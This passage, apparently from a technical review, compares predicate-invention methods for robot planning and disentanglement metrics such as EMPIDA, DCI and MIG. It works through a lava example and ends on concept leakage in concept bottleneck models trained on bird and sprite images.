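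Silver and colleagues (2023) select predicates for their value in planning. According to Liang and colleagues, this method favours small sets of predicates that make planning efficient, and it needs about 50 expert demonstrations. *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* uses a similar objective. A set of predicates scores well if the action rules learned from it reproduce the demonstrated plans and the planner examines few states. A predicate for an empty hand would score well because it lets the planner reject any plan in which the robot picks up a second object while holding the first. A predicate for the colour of a toy would be just as easy to name but would not reduce the planner's search. Like POPPI's preference for short programs, this objective does not measure whether people can understand the predicates.

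### Training a classifier from its effects

The same paper presents UniPred, a system that combines the two approaches. A language model proposes how each skill changes a predicate, and a neural network learns to recognise the predicate from examples. Here is a simplified proposal for `p_robot`, a predicate that ends up meaning "the hand is empty":

| Skill | Effect on `p_robot` |
|---|---|
| Pick up the wiper | −1 (becomes false) |
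| Wipe the table | 0 (no change) |
| Put the wiper down | +1 (becomes true) |

Nobody has to label the images by hand. If a skill has the effect t, where t is +1 or −1, the network's target outputs are

```
before the skill: (1 − t)/2
after the skill:  (1 + t)/2
```

Picking up the wiper therefore has a target of 1 before the action and 0 after it. If t is 0, training penalises the network only for changing its output.

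A wrong proposal produces contradictory targets. Suppose the language model proposed that wiping the table empties the hand. The image between wiping and putting the wiper down would have a target of 1 because it follows wiping, and a target of 0 because it precedes putting down. No classifier can satisfy both, so the error stays well above the usual acceptance threshold of 0.005. UniPred gives the error to the language model as a score, and the model proposes a different pattern.

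A person can often guess a predicate's name from its pattern of effects, but the pattern doesn't completely determine the meaning. For example, the predicate `P_toy_table_0` becomes false when the robot picks up a toy from the table, so "on the table" seems a good name. If the demonstrations only show toys on the table, in the gripper or in the box, then "neither in the gripper nor in the box" fits equally well, though only the second would be true of a toy on the floor.

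The name `P_toy_table_0` gives only the types of object involved. UniPred can still build a readable condition from the predicate by requiring it to be false of every toy. The robot must check this condition before wiping, or it might sweep toys off the table. UniPred calculates the condition from the individual toys instead of treating it as an effect of any skill, because picking up a toy makes the condition true only when that toy is the last one on the table. The logic is easy to follow once the reader interprets `P_toy_table_0` as "on the table".

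The closest comparison is with IVNTR, an earlier system that uses the same kind of training but searches for effect patterns without a language model. This table shows success rates on new problems for the three simulated tasks on which both systems worked.

| Task | IVNTR success | UniPred success | IVNTR learning time | UniPred learning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 94.0% | 95.2% | 85 min | 20 min |
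| Blocks | 73.2% | 81.6% | 216 min | 68 min |
| Tools | 100% | 100% | 753 min | 196 min |

UniPred learned 3.2 to 4.2 times faster, which supports the paper's claim of 3–4 times. Success differed little or not at all on two of the tasks. So the language model mainly saved time, and a learner can find useful predicates without one.

### Turning a name into code

VisualPredicator starts with names. The robot tries to solve some training tasks with almost empty action rules and records which attempts succeed. The system then prompts a vision-language model in three ways:

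- It shows states where a skill worked and states where it failed, and asks for a property that predicts which is which.
- It shows states before and after a successful skill, and asks what changed.
- It lists the existing predicates and asks for logical extensions of them.

For each idea, the model supplies a name, the types of object involved and a description, and then writes a short Python function. Here is a simplified version of one from a coffee-making task:

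```
def JugInMachine(jug, machine):
    if Holding(robot, jug):
        return False
    image = crop_to(jug, machine)
    return ask_model("the jug is inside the machine", image)
```

The last line is a question to the vision-language model. The robot's arm can hide the jug's handle, so Liang and colleagues also give the model the previous image, the previous action and its previous answer. This context should make the answers more accurate, but it also lets an answer depend partly on what usually happens after an action. A model that is told the robot has just completed `Pick` could answer that the robot is holding the jug without finding the jug in the image.

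The system keeps only some of the candidates. Early in learning, it looks for a small set of predicates that separates successful attempts from failed ones. In essence, the score is

```
(successes allowed + failures ruled out) / attempts − α × (number of predicates)
```

where α is a small penalty. Once the robot has found enough successful plans, the system switches to the planning objective of Silver and colleagues. In one coffee run, the robot began with 800 failed plans and had none after eight rounds, by which time it had chosen 9 of 46 candidates.

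Both approaches therefore use much the same test to decide which predicates to keep, based on the predicates' truth values and not their names. If the vision-language model answers a question erratically, the predicate scores badly and is dropped, though a later round may propose a better wording. This removes a lot of noise, but a predicate that consistently measures something other than what its name describes will be kept if it helps the planner.

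The table shows the percentage of test problems that different versions solved, averaged over five runs.

| Task | VisualPredicator | Hand-designed predicates | Object features only | No invention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering targets | 100 | 100 | 100 | 68.0 |
| Stacking blocks | 96.0 | 94.0 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| Covering, with heavy blocks | 97.0 | 100 | 46.0 | 36.7 |
| Making coffee | 65.3 | 99.3 | 68.0 | 0 |
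| Balancing a beam | 100 | 100 | 20.0 | 25.3 |

The version with only object features could not query the vision-language model or define one predicate in terms of others. It did much worse than the full system on three of the tasks. On coffee, the two versions performed about the same, and both fell far short of the hand-designed predicates. The coffee results therefore give no evidence that questions about images helped, although Liang and colleagues write that the version with only object features couldn't reliably tell whether the jug was in the machine.

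*ExoPredicator* extends this approach to changes that continue without the robot. Its predicates are also short programs that can question a vision-language model about what the robot sees. When the robot turns on a tap above a jug, the jug fills some time later. The model represents this as a causal process with:

- conditions that must hold at the start
- conditions that must continue to hold
- an effect
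- a weight for how reliably the effect follows
- a probability distribution over the delay

A language model proposes predicates and processes, and the system looks for the predicates that maximise

```
p(data | processes) × p(processes) × p(predicates)
```

The last two factors favour simpler models. A predicate such as "the jug is full" can become true some time after the action that causes it, so the robot can turn on the tap, do something else and come back later. The score depends on how well the predicates explain the data, not on their names.

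### Inventing a predicate when the model is wrong

*SkillWrapper* starts with no predicates at all and requests one only when its model can't account for something that happened. The robot tries out sequences of skills, chosen partly to produce a mixture of successes and failures. The system then asks GPT-5 for a new predicate in either of two situations:

- One attempt at a skill succeeded and another failed, but the model predicts success for both.
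- A successful attempt and a failed attempt at the same skill changed the same atoms in the model.

Suppose the robot picks up a mug, then tries to pick up a knife while still holding the mug and fails. A model with no predicates cannot distinguish the two starting states, so it predicts success for both. GPT-5 receives the two cases and might propose `hand_empty`. The system then asks GPT-5 whether `hand_empty` is true in each recorded image, learns new action rules that can use it, and keeps the predicate if the rules fit all the recorded attempts well enough.

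The other situation matters for skills that nothing else depends on. In one of the robot experiments, no skill required the robot to have spread peanut butter first, so the failure of another skill could never have revealed the need for a predicate about peanut butter. The system still needed one to distinguish a successful attempt at spreading from a failed one.

The paper proves that once the system has resolved all such conflicts, its model correctly separates successes from failures in every recorded attempt. Suppose the model still predicted success for an attempt that failed. The rule behind that prediction must have come from some successful attempt. The two attempts would then form a conflict of the kind described in the first bullet, which the system would already have resolved.

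The proof does not require GPT-5's answers about the images to be correct. If GPT-5 answered every question about `hand_empty` based on the arm's position, the guarantee would still hold as long as those answers separated the successes from the failures. Another theorem, about errors on new attempts, does assume correct answers.

The researchers tested the system in a simulated kitchen. The table gives average success rates over five runs. Success on an impossible problem means recognising that no plan exists.

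| Method | Easy | Hard | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillWrapper | 74.0% | 40.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 proposes predicates in batches | 23.3% | 1.7% | 63.3% |
| Simulator's built-in predicates | 79.0% | 22.0% | 42.0% |
| Rules written by an expert | 81.0% | 58.1% | 100% |

GPT-5 did far worse when it was given all the images and proposed predicates in batches, so the conflicts were an important source of guidance. More surprisingly, the built-in predicates led to fewer solutions on hard problems than the invented ones, even though their truth values were perfectly accurate. Planning success is therefore a poor measure of whether predicates match their names, since a planner can do badly with accurate predicates and could do well with inaccurate ones.

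### Names that don't fit

VisualPredicator's printed code contains some mismatches that we can find by reading it. In the block-stacking task, the vision-language model wrote a predicate called `EmptyGripper`:

```
def EmptyGripper(robot):
    if fingers(robot) < 1:
        return False
    return True
```

According to its description, the function checks the image, but it only reads the position of the fingers. When the gripper has closed on nothing, it is empty, yet the function returns false. `GripperOpen`, the name of a very similar predicate in another task, would be accurate here too. The mistake doesn't affect ordinary plans, in which the gripper presumably closes only to grasp something.

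`JugTilted`, from the coffee task, is true when a number called `rot` differs from zero by more than 0.1. A comment in the code states the assumption that zero means "upright". But the jug may start out turned the wrong way, in which case the robot has to use a skill called `Twist` before picking it up. This suggests that `rot` measures how far the jug has turned on the table. If so, a jug that stands level can count as tilted. The robot can still plan with the predicate, but its name might lead a person to think the coffee could spill.

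`IsBlack` is accurately named but has a different problem. In one task, some blocks are too heavy to lift, and the learned rule for `Pick` requires a block to be black. The rule works because the heavy blocks are white, so a person who asks why the robot won't pick up a block learns about its colour instead of its weight. The rule would fail on a heavy black block, such as one made of marble.

Liang and colleagues originally wanted to use wood and metal blocks. The vision-language model proposed the sensible names `IsWood` and `IsMetal` but could not judge these predicates accurately enough from the images. The researchers report that black and white blocks didn't solve the problem either and that they eventually used red and green ones, although the printed example still contains `IsBlack`. They also supplied the predicate for a full jug themselves, because the model could not recognise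 one reliably enough.

Some errors appear only in the learned rules. In one coffee rule, turning on the machine fills the jug and makes `JugInMachine` false. In three of the four pouring rules, the robot is no longer holding the jug after it pours. Unless these effects really occur in the simulator, the vision-language model probably gave wrong answers after those actions, and the system built those answers into its rules.

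UniPred's comparison with Pix2Pred, which asks a vision-language model to propose predicates and judge them in each image, measures how much such errors can matter. In cluttered scenes, Pix2Pred failed to propose important predicates, including one for an empty hand. The researchers therefore gave it an ideal set of predicates. In a further test, they also gave it the correct answers for one of them, `Near(robot, box)`. These are the success rates on new planning problems from real images:

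| Method | Table cleaning | Finding objects in clutter |
|---|---|---|
| Pix2Pred, ideal predicates | 33.3% | 18.0% |
| Pix2Pred, ideal predicates and correct answers for `Near` | 73.3% | 87.3% |
| UniPred | 92.0% | 98.0% |

The first two rows use the same predicate names, but correct truth values for a single predicate more than doubled the success rate on one task and nearly quintupled it on the other. A planner can therefore have the right names and still fail because it gets the predicates' truth values wrong.

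UniPred's claim of 2–4 times higher success seems to rest on the comparison with ideal predicates, where the ratios on the training problems are 2.0 and 4.3. On the new problems they are 2.8 and 5.4. With correct answers for `Near`, UniPred's advantage is at most 1.6 times. The researchers caution that they compared whole systems rather than methods of invention alone. UniPred's classifiers also learned from 20 demonstrations of each task, while Pix2Pred relied on GPT-4o without further training. A current vision-language model would probably make fewer mistakes. UniPred's remaining failures on the real robot also came mainly from classifiers that misjudged unfamiliar states.

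### Readable names and readable definitions

SkillWrapper describes its representations as "human-interpretable" and says that earlier methods, including those of Konidaris and Silver and their colleagues, often produce representations that are "not directly human-interpretable". This contrast is fair for the predicates' names but not necessarily for their definitions. A person can read a small decision tree, or a threshold on the position of the fingers, and work out exactly when the predicate is true. A predicate evaluated by asking GPT-5 has a clear name, but nobody can read how GPT-5 arrives at its answer. We could find the fault in `EmptyGripper` because it had both a name and a readable definition, whereas for `JugInMachine` we can only see that something went wrong.

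In SkillWrapper, GPT-5 uses a predicate's name as an instruction for classifying images. Replacing `hand_empty` with `g3` would leave it without a description of the condition to check for, whereas replacing `inv` with `g3` in the grandparent rules would not change how the program works. We therefore have more reason to expect the name to match the predicate's meaning than if someone had added it afterwards. How closely it matches depends on how GPT-5 interprets the phrase in those particular images.

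Names also help people notice bad rules. A version of VisualPredicator with a simpler method for learning preconditions sometimes learned a rule that the jug had to be in the machine before the robot could pour from it. This did no harm with one cup, but with several, the robot kept putting the jug back between cups. Anyone who saw `JugInMachine` in the pouring rule would probably notice the mistake at once, but not if the predicate were called `z17`.

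VisualPredicator claims "improved interpretability" in its abstract but measures only success rates and planning effort. It reports no trial with readers and no comparison between the predicates' outputs and human labels. SkillWrapper does evaluate how accurately GPT-5 classifies predicates, including with unfamiliar objects and under different lighting and camera angles. This tests much more directly whether a predicate matches its name.

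The images in such a test should include cases in which the name and a likely substitute disagree, such as a closed but empty gripper, a level jug that faces the wrong way or a jug just in front of the coffee machine. If `EmptyGripper` is wrong only when the gripper has closed on nothing, and that never happens during normal operation, images from normal operation would give it a perfect score. As in the test suggested for the road-network names, the labels should come from people who have seen only the name.

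## Sprite images: how disentanglement is defined and measured

Photographs make it hard to check whether a robot's predicate responds only to what its name describes, because nobody has fully recorded what else varied between the photographs. Researchers who study disentanglement avoid this problem by generating their own images. One popular collection is dSprites, which Loic Matthey and colleagues released in 2017. Each 64×64-pixel image shows one white shape, the sprite, on a black background.

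A program draws each picture from five generative factors: shape (3 options), size (6), rotation (40), horizontal position (32) and vertical position (32). The collection contains every combination exactly once, for a total of 737,280 pictures. A researcher can therefore test how any element of a learned representation responds when only the size changes. The elements are usually numbers, but the same tests work for predicates, which have only two values.

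### Two meanings of "disentangled"

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, distinguish two uses of the word:

- *Variables* are disentangled if someone can change each of them without changing the others. Colour and shape are an example, since repainting a cube doesn't turn it into a ball.
- A *representation* is disentangled, in the sense used so far, if each of its elements tracks at most one such variable.

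Disentangled variables can still be correlated. *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* (Suter, Miladinović and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot that trains on objects from 3D printers, some of which can make certain shapes only in certain colours. Colour then helps to predict shape in the robot's data, so even an element that responds only to shape will be correlated with colour. To find out what the element responds to, we have to change an object's colour without changing its shape.

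### Holding one factor fixed

Suter and colleagues turn this idea into a measure called EMPIDA (expected maximal post-interventional disagreement). For a factor G and an element M, it works as follows:

1. Set G to some value g, let the other factors vary as usual, and record the distribution of M.
2. Keep G at g, set all the other factors to particular values, and measure how far the distribution of M moves.
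3. Try every setting of the other factors and keep the largest movement.
4. Repeat for each value g and average the results, giving more weight to common values.

As a formula:

```
EMPIDA(G,M) = mean over g of [ max over r of d( P(M | set G=g),

P(M | set G=g, others=r) ) ]
```

Here r is a setting of the other factors and d is a distance between distributions. Suter and colleagues use the difference between the two means, while Marconato and colleagues allow other distances. If M depends only on G, changing the other factors does not change it, and the score is 0. We take each element's lowest score across the factors, and the representation is disentangled if this is 0 for every element.

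### DCI and the mutual information gap

Two other scores are more common. Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams proposed DCI in 2018. The letters stand for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, and only the disentanglement part matters here. A researcher trains a predictor for each factor, using all the elements as inputs, and measures how much each element contributes to each prediction. For a given element, these contributions become proportions p₁ to p_K, one for each of the K factors. *Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics* (2025) gives the element's score as

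```
D = 1 − H(p₁, …, p_K)
```

H is entropy scaled to run from 0 to 1, and it is highest when the proportions are equal. In dSprites, an element that contributes only to predictions of size scores 1. One whose contributions go 80% to horizontal position and 20% to vertical position scores about 0.69, and one that contributes equally to all five factors scores 0. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to elements with larger contributions.

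The mutual information gap, or MIG, starts from the factors instead. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, take each factor G and find the two elements, M₁ and M₂, that carry the most information about it. The gap is

```
gap = ( I(M₁;G) − I(M₂;G) ) / H(G)
```

where I(M;G) is the number of bits that M provides about G, and H(G) is the number of bits needed to specify G completely. MIG is the mean gap over all the factors. The gap is 1 if one element determines the factor and no other element carries any information about it.

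The two scores differ in how they treat duplicates. If two elements both encode size and nothing else, each gets a perfect DCI score, but the gap for size is 0. Chen and colleagues intended this because they regard the second copy as unnecessary. Robotics researchers still use both scores. *GDLAM* (2026), for example, compares a learned code for robot actions with seven factors, six for the robot's hand movement and one for its gripper.

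Neither score involves deliberately changing the factors, and Suter and colleagues found a case where this mattered. Among 50 elements from five models trained on dSprites, one that mainly tracked size ranked in the top 18% on DCI and the top third on a different score based on mutual information. But it ranked in the bottom 4% on their intervention score, because changing the sprite's position or rotation could change the element's value considerably while the size stayed the same. Scores that compare an element with one factor at a time can miss such effects when the effects are noisy or when several of them add up.

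### Why pictures alone are not enough

All these scores require knowing the true factors. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that a learner that lacks this knowledge cannot find a disentangled representation without further assumptions about both the learner and the data.

The simplest case has two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, which both follow the same bell curve centred on zero. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud of points. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

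```
u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2        u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2
```

The cloud looks the same after the turn. The new variables are also independent and follow the same bell curve, but each of them depends on both of the old ones. We could rewrite the drawing program to start from u₁ and u₂, and it would produce the same pictures in the same proportions. A learner that sees only pictures can't tell which program made them. Any representation it finds will therefore be entangled with respect to at least one of the two programs.

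The theorem extends this to two or more independent continuous factors, including those whose joint distribution isn't rotationally symmetric. There are infinitely many ways to recode the factors so that every new variable depends on every old one while the distribution stays the same.

The task isn't hopeless in practice, because a learner's built-in preferences may happen to suit its data. Locatello and colleagues conclude that researchers should state those preferences openly, and they mention interaction and sequences over time as promising settings. An agent that acts sees what changes after each action, which is evidence the theorem leaves out. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to Latplan, which learns from pairs of pictures, or to the lava-crossing agent.

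They also compared six methods based on the variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE is an autoencoder, like the one in Latplan, with an added pressure that keeps its elements close to independent random variables. They trained each method with six strengths of this pressure and 50 random seeds on seven sets of images, for a total of 12,600 models. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed.

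Two runs of the same program with the same settings could produce quite different representations, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick the better one without labels. They also tried choosing settings on one set of images, where labels were available, and using them on another. Judged by the same score, the resulting model was at least as good as a randomly chosen one in 59.3% of trials, compared with about half expected by chance.

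DCI and MIG agreed well in this experiment, although agreement between scores varied across sets of images. The longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), emphasizes the disagreements more. Neither version found that disentangled representations reliably reduced the number of examples a later learner needed. Locatello and colleagues named interpretability as a possible benefit that researchers had yet to demonstrate.

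### Can people use a disentangled representation?

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, tested this with sliders. Participants saw two pictures and had one slider for each element of the representation. Moving a slider changed the first picture, and participants tried to make it match the second with at least 90% agreement. They could move on after 30 seconds of trying without success.

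The researchers used dSprites and Sinelines, a set of curves each made by adding a wave to a straight line. Both datasets have five factors. For each dataset, 15 people recruited online tried three models: an ordinary autoencoder, a VAE and a model whose sliders controlled the true factors. They rated the difficulty from 1 to 7.

| Images | Model | DCI | MIG | Matches completed | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
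| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites | True factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Sinelines | True factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |

People did better with more disentangled models on both sets. In a small pilot, participants also thought aloud. With the true factors of dSprites, one participant worked out what all five sliders did during the first question. With the VAE, the same participant found that two sliders moved the sprite "in the diagonal way". The elements those sliders controlled kept position fairly separate from shape but mixed horizontal and vertical position.

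The scores don't capture everything that made a model hard to use. The two VAEs have the same DCI, but people found the one for dSprites much harder to use. Ross and colleagues suggest that the diagonal sliders were part of the reason, though the two tasks also differed in other ways.

The experiment also cannot separate disentanglement from orderliness. Each true-factor slider controlled one factor, but it also moved through that factor's values in a sensible order. A slider that controlled only size but jumped from small to large to medium would be perfectly disentangled, yet awkward to use. Similarly, a predicate that holds only for sizes 1, 4 and 5 depends on one factor, but few people would have a name for it.

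The researchers compared the sliders with a simpler test, in which people looked at examples and guessed whether one element was low, medium or high in a new picture. This test did not clearly distinguish the models. In one version, people were right 81% of the time with the autoencoder for Sinelines and only 65% of the time with the true factors. Pilot participants said they matched pictures by eye without working out what the element meant. Tests of whether people understand a robot's predicates could have the same problem if the test pictures resemble the examples too closely.

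Handwritten digits were a more realistic test because nobody knows their true factors. People completed 73% of the matches with a model that had used some labels to separate the digit from the style of writing, compared with 38% for an ordinary autoencoder. In a separate study with ten students, several independently chose names such as "number" and "class" for the digit control. None of the students said they could make sense of the autoencoder.

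### Problems with the scores

More recent work has found that high scores can be misleading. *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology* (2026) tested a type of VAE on dSprites, first with all five factors varying and then with only two at a time. The VAE's modularity score, which measures whether each element tracks a single factor, was lower for most pairs than for all five factors together. The model separated the two position factors well, which raised the average enough to hide mixing elsewhere.

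Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, built artificial representations whose faults they knew in advance and checked whether the usual scores would detect them. Several results matter for anyone who wants to score a set of invented predicates:

- **Too many elements.** DCI gave a mixed-up representation about 0.42 when it had 1.5 elements for each factor and about 0.80 when it had ten, although the extra elements did nothing to separate the factors.
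- **Too few examples.** A score called MCC pairs each factor with an element that correlates with it. It gave pure noise 0.83 when there were half as many elements as examples. The lava-crossing agent had 28 invented predicates after 23 steps, so its own history would be far too short for such a test.
- **Missing factors.** MCC was perfect even when the representation kept only one factor and dropped all the others. The paper's opening figure attributes the same fault to DCI, but its detailed results show DCI falling steadily as factors disappear.

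Joshi and colleagues did not study discrete factors, so their exact figures may not apply to predicates. Using several scores still seems sensible. *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* (2026) ranks models by their average position on four scores, including DCI and the intervention score of Suter and colleagues.

### Lava ahead, moving ahead

None of these papers applies the measures to logical predicates, so this example is our own. Suppose two fair coins determine the state of a small world. The first sets whether there is lava ahead (A), and the second sets whether the agent is moving ahead (B). A and B are the generative factors, and we want to score three predicates: A, "A and B", and "exactly one of A and B".

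| A | B | A and B | Exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false |
| true | false | false | true |
| false | true | false | true |
| false | false | false | false |

We use total variation as the distance in EMPIDA. For a predicate, this is just the change in the probability that it is true.

The predicate A scores 0. Once we fix the factor A, changing B has no effect on it.

When A is held true, "A and B" is true exactly when B is, so its probability is 0.5. Setting B moves this to either 1 or 0, a change of 0.5. When A is held false, the predicate is false whatever B's value, so the change is 0. The average change is 0.25, and holding B fixed and setting A gives the same result.

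If we hold A true, "exactly one" is true when B is false, so its probability is again 0.5, and setting B changes it by 0.5. The same happens when we hold A false. The average is 0.5, and by symmetry, holding B fixed instead doesn't help.

Suter and colleagues also convert EMPIDA to a scale on which 1 is perfect and 0 means holding the factor fixed gives no protection. They divide it by the largest change possible when no factor is fixed, and subtract the result from 1. On this scale, A scores 1, "A and B" scores about 0.67 and "exactly one" scores 0.

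### Independent elements that still mix factors

Suppose a learner describes this world with two predicates, "exactly one" and B. They are statistically independent, since knowing B leaves the chance of "exactly one" at 50%. They also lose no information, because A is true whenever exactly one of the two is true. A method that selects only for independence and accurate reconstruction would therefore not favor A and B over this pair. Yet "exactly one" depends on both factors, so the representation is entangled.

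This is a small Boolean counterpart of the impossibility result. If we had started with "exactly one" and B as the factors, A would have been the mixture and would have scored 0.5, so we can't tell from the coin tosses alone which pair is basic. We prefer A and B because lava is a thing in the world and "exactly one" is not, but a learner would need other information to share that preference, such as the primitives its designers supplied.

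The scores treat this representation differently from one that simply adds a combined predicate to A and B:

| Predicates | MIG | DCI | Worst EMPIDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A, B, "A and B" | 0.69 | 1 | 0.25 |
| A, B, "exactly one" | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| "exactly one", B | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.5 |

These DCI figures assume that a predictor uses no more elements than it needs and that, if it needs two, they get equal credit. In the second and third rows, the predictors can use A and B directly and ignore the combined predicate, so DCI stays at 1. MIG also fails to detect the mixture in the third row, because "exactly one" alone provides no information about A or B.

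DCI detects a problem in the last row but attributes it to the wrong predicate. Predicting A requires both B and "exactly one", while predicting B requires only B. "Exactly one" is therefore useful for one factor and gets a perfect 1, while B is useful for both and gets about 0.08. EMPIDA correctly attributes the problem to "exactly one", which gets 0.5, while B gets 0.

EMPIDA has its own weakness, because its score depends on how common the conditions are. If there is lava ahead in only one state in a hundred, the score of "A and B" falls from 0.25 to 0.005, since the predicate is false in the other 99 states whatever the agent does. A predicate for a rare danger can therefore look almost perfectly disentangled even though it combines as many conditions as before.

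### Why composed predicates fail

"A and B" means "moving into lava", which is very easy to interpret, but it fails the test because it combines two conditions. Adding a third fair condition, such as being alive, would raise its score from 0.25 to 0.375, and further conditions would bring it closer to 0.5. The lava-crossing agent needs such combinations to predict its death, so requiring every predicate in a world model to be disentangled would exclude the predicates that contribute most to prediction.

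One could reply that "moving into lava" is itself a factor. The choice of factors does depend on the level of description. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electrical circuit in which voltage equals current times resistance. A learner that tracks voltage has found something real, even though the other two quantities determine it. Similarly, an agent's position in a grid world is one factor if we describe it by cell and two if we describe it by row and column.

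Adding "moving into lava" to the list of factors doesn't solve the problem. The factors would no longer be disentangled, because making that one true would require making A and B true. Joshi and colleagues found that no existing score can detect when one factor is redundant because several others jointly determine it.

A hierarchy of predicates therefore needs a different standard. *Disentangled Representation Learning* (2022) describes images of shapes in which a factor called phase matters only when the shape is a moon. *Benchmarks, Algorithms, and Metrics for Hierarchical Disentanglement* (2021) develops scores for such data. This work is only a partial precedent because one factor in these hierarchies determines whether another applies, whereas the hierarchy in a logic program consists of definitions built from other definitions.

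For logic programs, we could test disentanglement level by level. This is a suggestion, not an established measure, and it has two conditions:

1. Each predicate at the bottom level tracks at most one generative factor.
2. Each higher predicate depends on the world only through the predicates in its definition. If we hold those fixed and change anything else, its truth value stays the same.

The set containing A, B and "A and B" passes, with A and B at the bottom and "A and B" above them. The pair "exactly one" and B fails, because "exactly one" is at the bottom and mixes two factors. Adding A lets "exactly one" move up a level, and the set passes. The test allows a combined predicate only if its parts are also available separately, so that a reader can take it apart.

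A predicate defined by a rule meets the second condition automatically, so whether a hierarchy of such predicates passes depends on its bottom level. If the lava-crossing agent's hierarchy passes, that is largely because its designers supplied the primitives. A robot that evaluates predicates by querying a vision-language model could fail either condition. For example, the model's output for `JugInMachine` might change with the previous action even when the jug and the machine have not moved.

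This standard would still accept some strange predicates. "Red or near a wall" passes if `red` and `near_wall` are both at the bottom level, and so does "exactly one of lava ahead and moving ahead" when it is built from A and B. A reader could break either predicate into its parts, but that doesn't make it useful. The second predicate, for example, is a poor guide to danger because it is false both when the agent walks into lava and when it stands still with no lava ahead.

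## Bird and sprite classifiers: labelled concepts that carry other information

People can keep a learner from inventing concepts like "red or near a wall" by choosing the concepts themselves and labelling examples of each. A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first predicts these chosen concepts, such as wing colour, and then predicts the answer from them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) showed that such models can be nearly as accurate as ordinary networks. Each concept has a name from the start, but it may also carry information that the name doesn't cover, a problem called concept leakage.

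### Identifying birds by their features

Koh and colleagues used CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with labels for 112 yes-or-no attributes. One network predicts the attributes from a photograph, and a linear layer predicts the species from the attributes. The researchers trained these two parts in three ways:

- **Independent:** the parts learn separately, and the species predictor learns from the labelled attributes.
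- **Sequential:** the attribute predictor learns first, and the species predictor then learns from its outputs.
- **Joint:** both parts learn together, and training minimises a weighted sum of their errors.

| Model | Species errors | Attribute errors | Species errors, new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 48.2% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 49.6% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 48.2% |
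| Ordinary network | 17.5% | – | 62.7% |

For the last column, the researchers retrained the models on birds pasted onto new backgrounds, pairing each species with one type of scene, and changed the pairings for the test. The concept models did better, probably because several species share each attribute, so each attribute appeared against several backgrounds during training.

A person can also correct a concept. If the model outputs "black wing" for a brown wing, a birdwatcher can change that value, and the species prediction may change with it. In simulations, such corrections made the bird models substantially more accurate. The same researchers also trained models to grade arthritis in knee x-rays on a scale from 0 to 3. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

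The attribute labels describe the species rather than the bird in the photograph, because Koh and colleagues cleaned up noisy labels by majority vote. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings". A network could therefore get every attribute right by recognising the species from its head and outputting that species' usual wing colour, so an attribute error of 3% does not show that the concepts match their names.

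Some evidence suggests that this happens. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) used saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of a picture influences an output. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. The researchers caution that saliency methods may not suit these models. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) used a different method and also found that a part of the bird need not be visible for a model to make a prediction about it.

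This also affects corrections. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) considers a score labelled "curved beak" that reflects the look of the whole species. If a person examines the beak and corrects the score, the species predictor receives a value that means something different from the scores it learned to use.

### Recovering position from shape and size

Marconato and colleagues illustrate leakage with the sprite images. They train a network to report shape and size from fully labelled pictures, all with the sprite in the centre, then freeze the network and move the sprites towards the edges. A second classifier receives only the shape and size outputs and has to tell whether the sprite is closer to the top-right or the bottom-left corner. It can do better than chance, even though a sprite's shape and size don't indicate its position.

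This is possible because the outputs are numbers rather than yes-or-no answers. In a hypothetical case, the score for "small" might be 0.97 near one corner and 0.91 near the other. Both scores correctly indicate a small sprite, but the difference between them reveals its position. Training did nothing to prevent this, since every training sprite was in the centre.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, measured leakage with handwritten digits. They trained detectors for "is a 4" and "is a 5", then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two detectors' scores. The pictures for this task contained no fours or fives, so both concepts were always false and the expected accuracy was 50%, but the network reached 69%. A score reflects how close a picture is to the detector's boundary, so it also carries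 information about how the other digits look.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the number of bits that the scores add about the answer once the true-or-false concepts are known:

```
leakage = H(answer | concepts) − H(answer | concepts, scores)
```

For the digits, the first term is 1 bit, because the concepts are always false and so carry no information about whether a digit is odd. An accuracy of 69% implies that the scores supply at least 0.11 bits.

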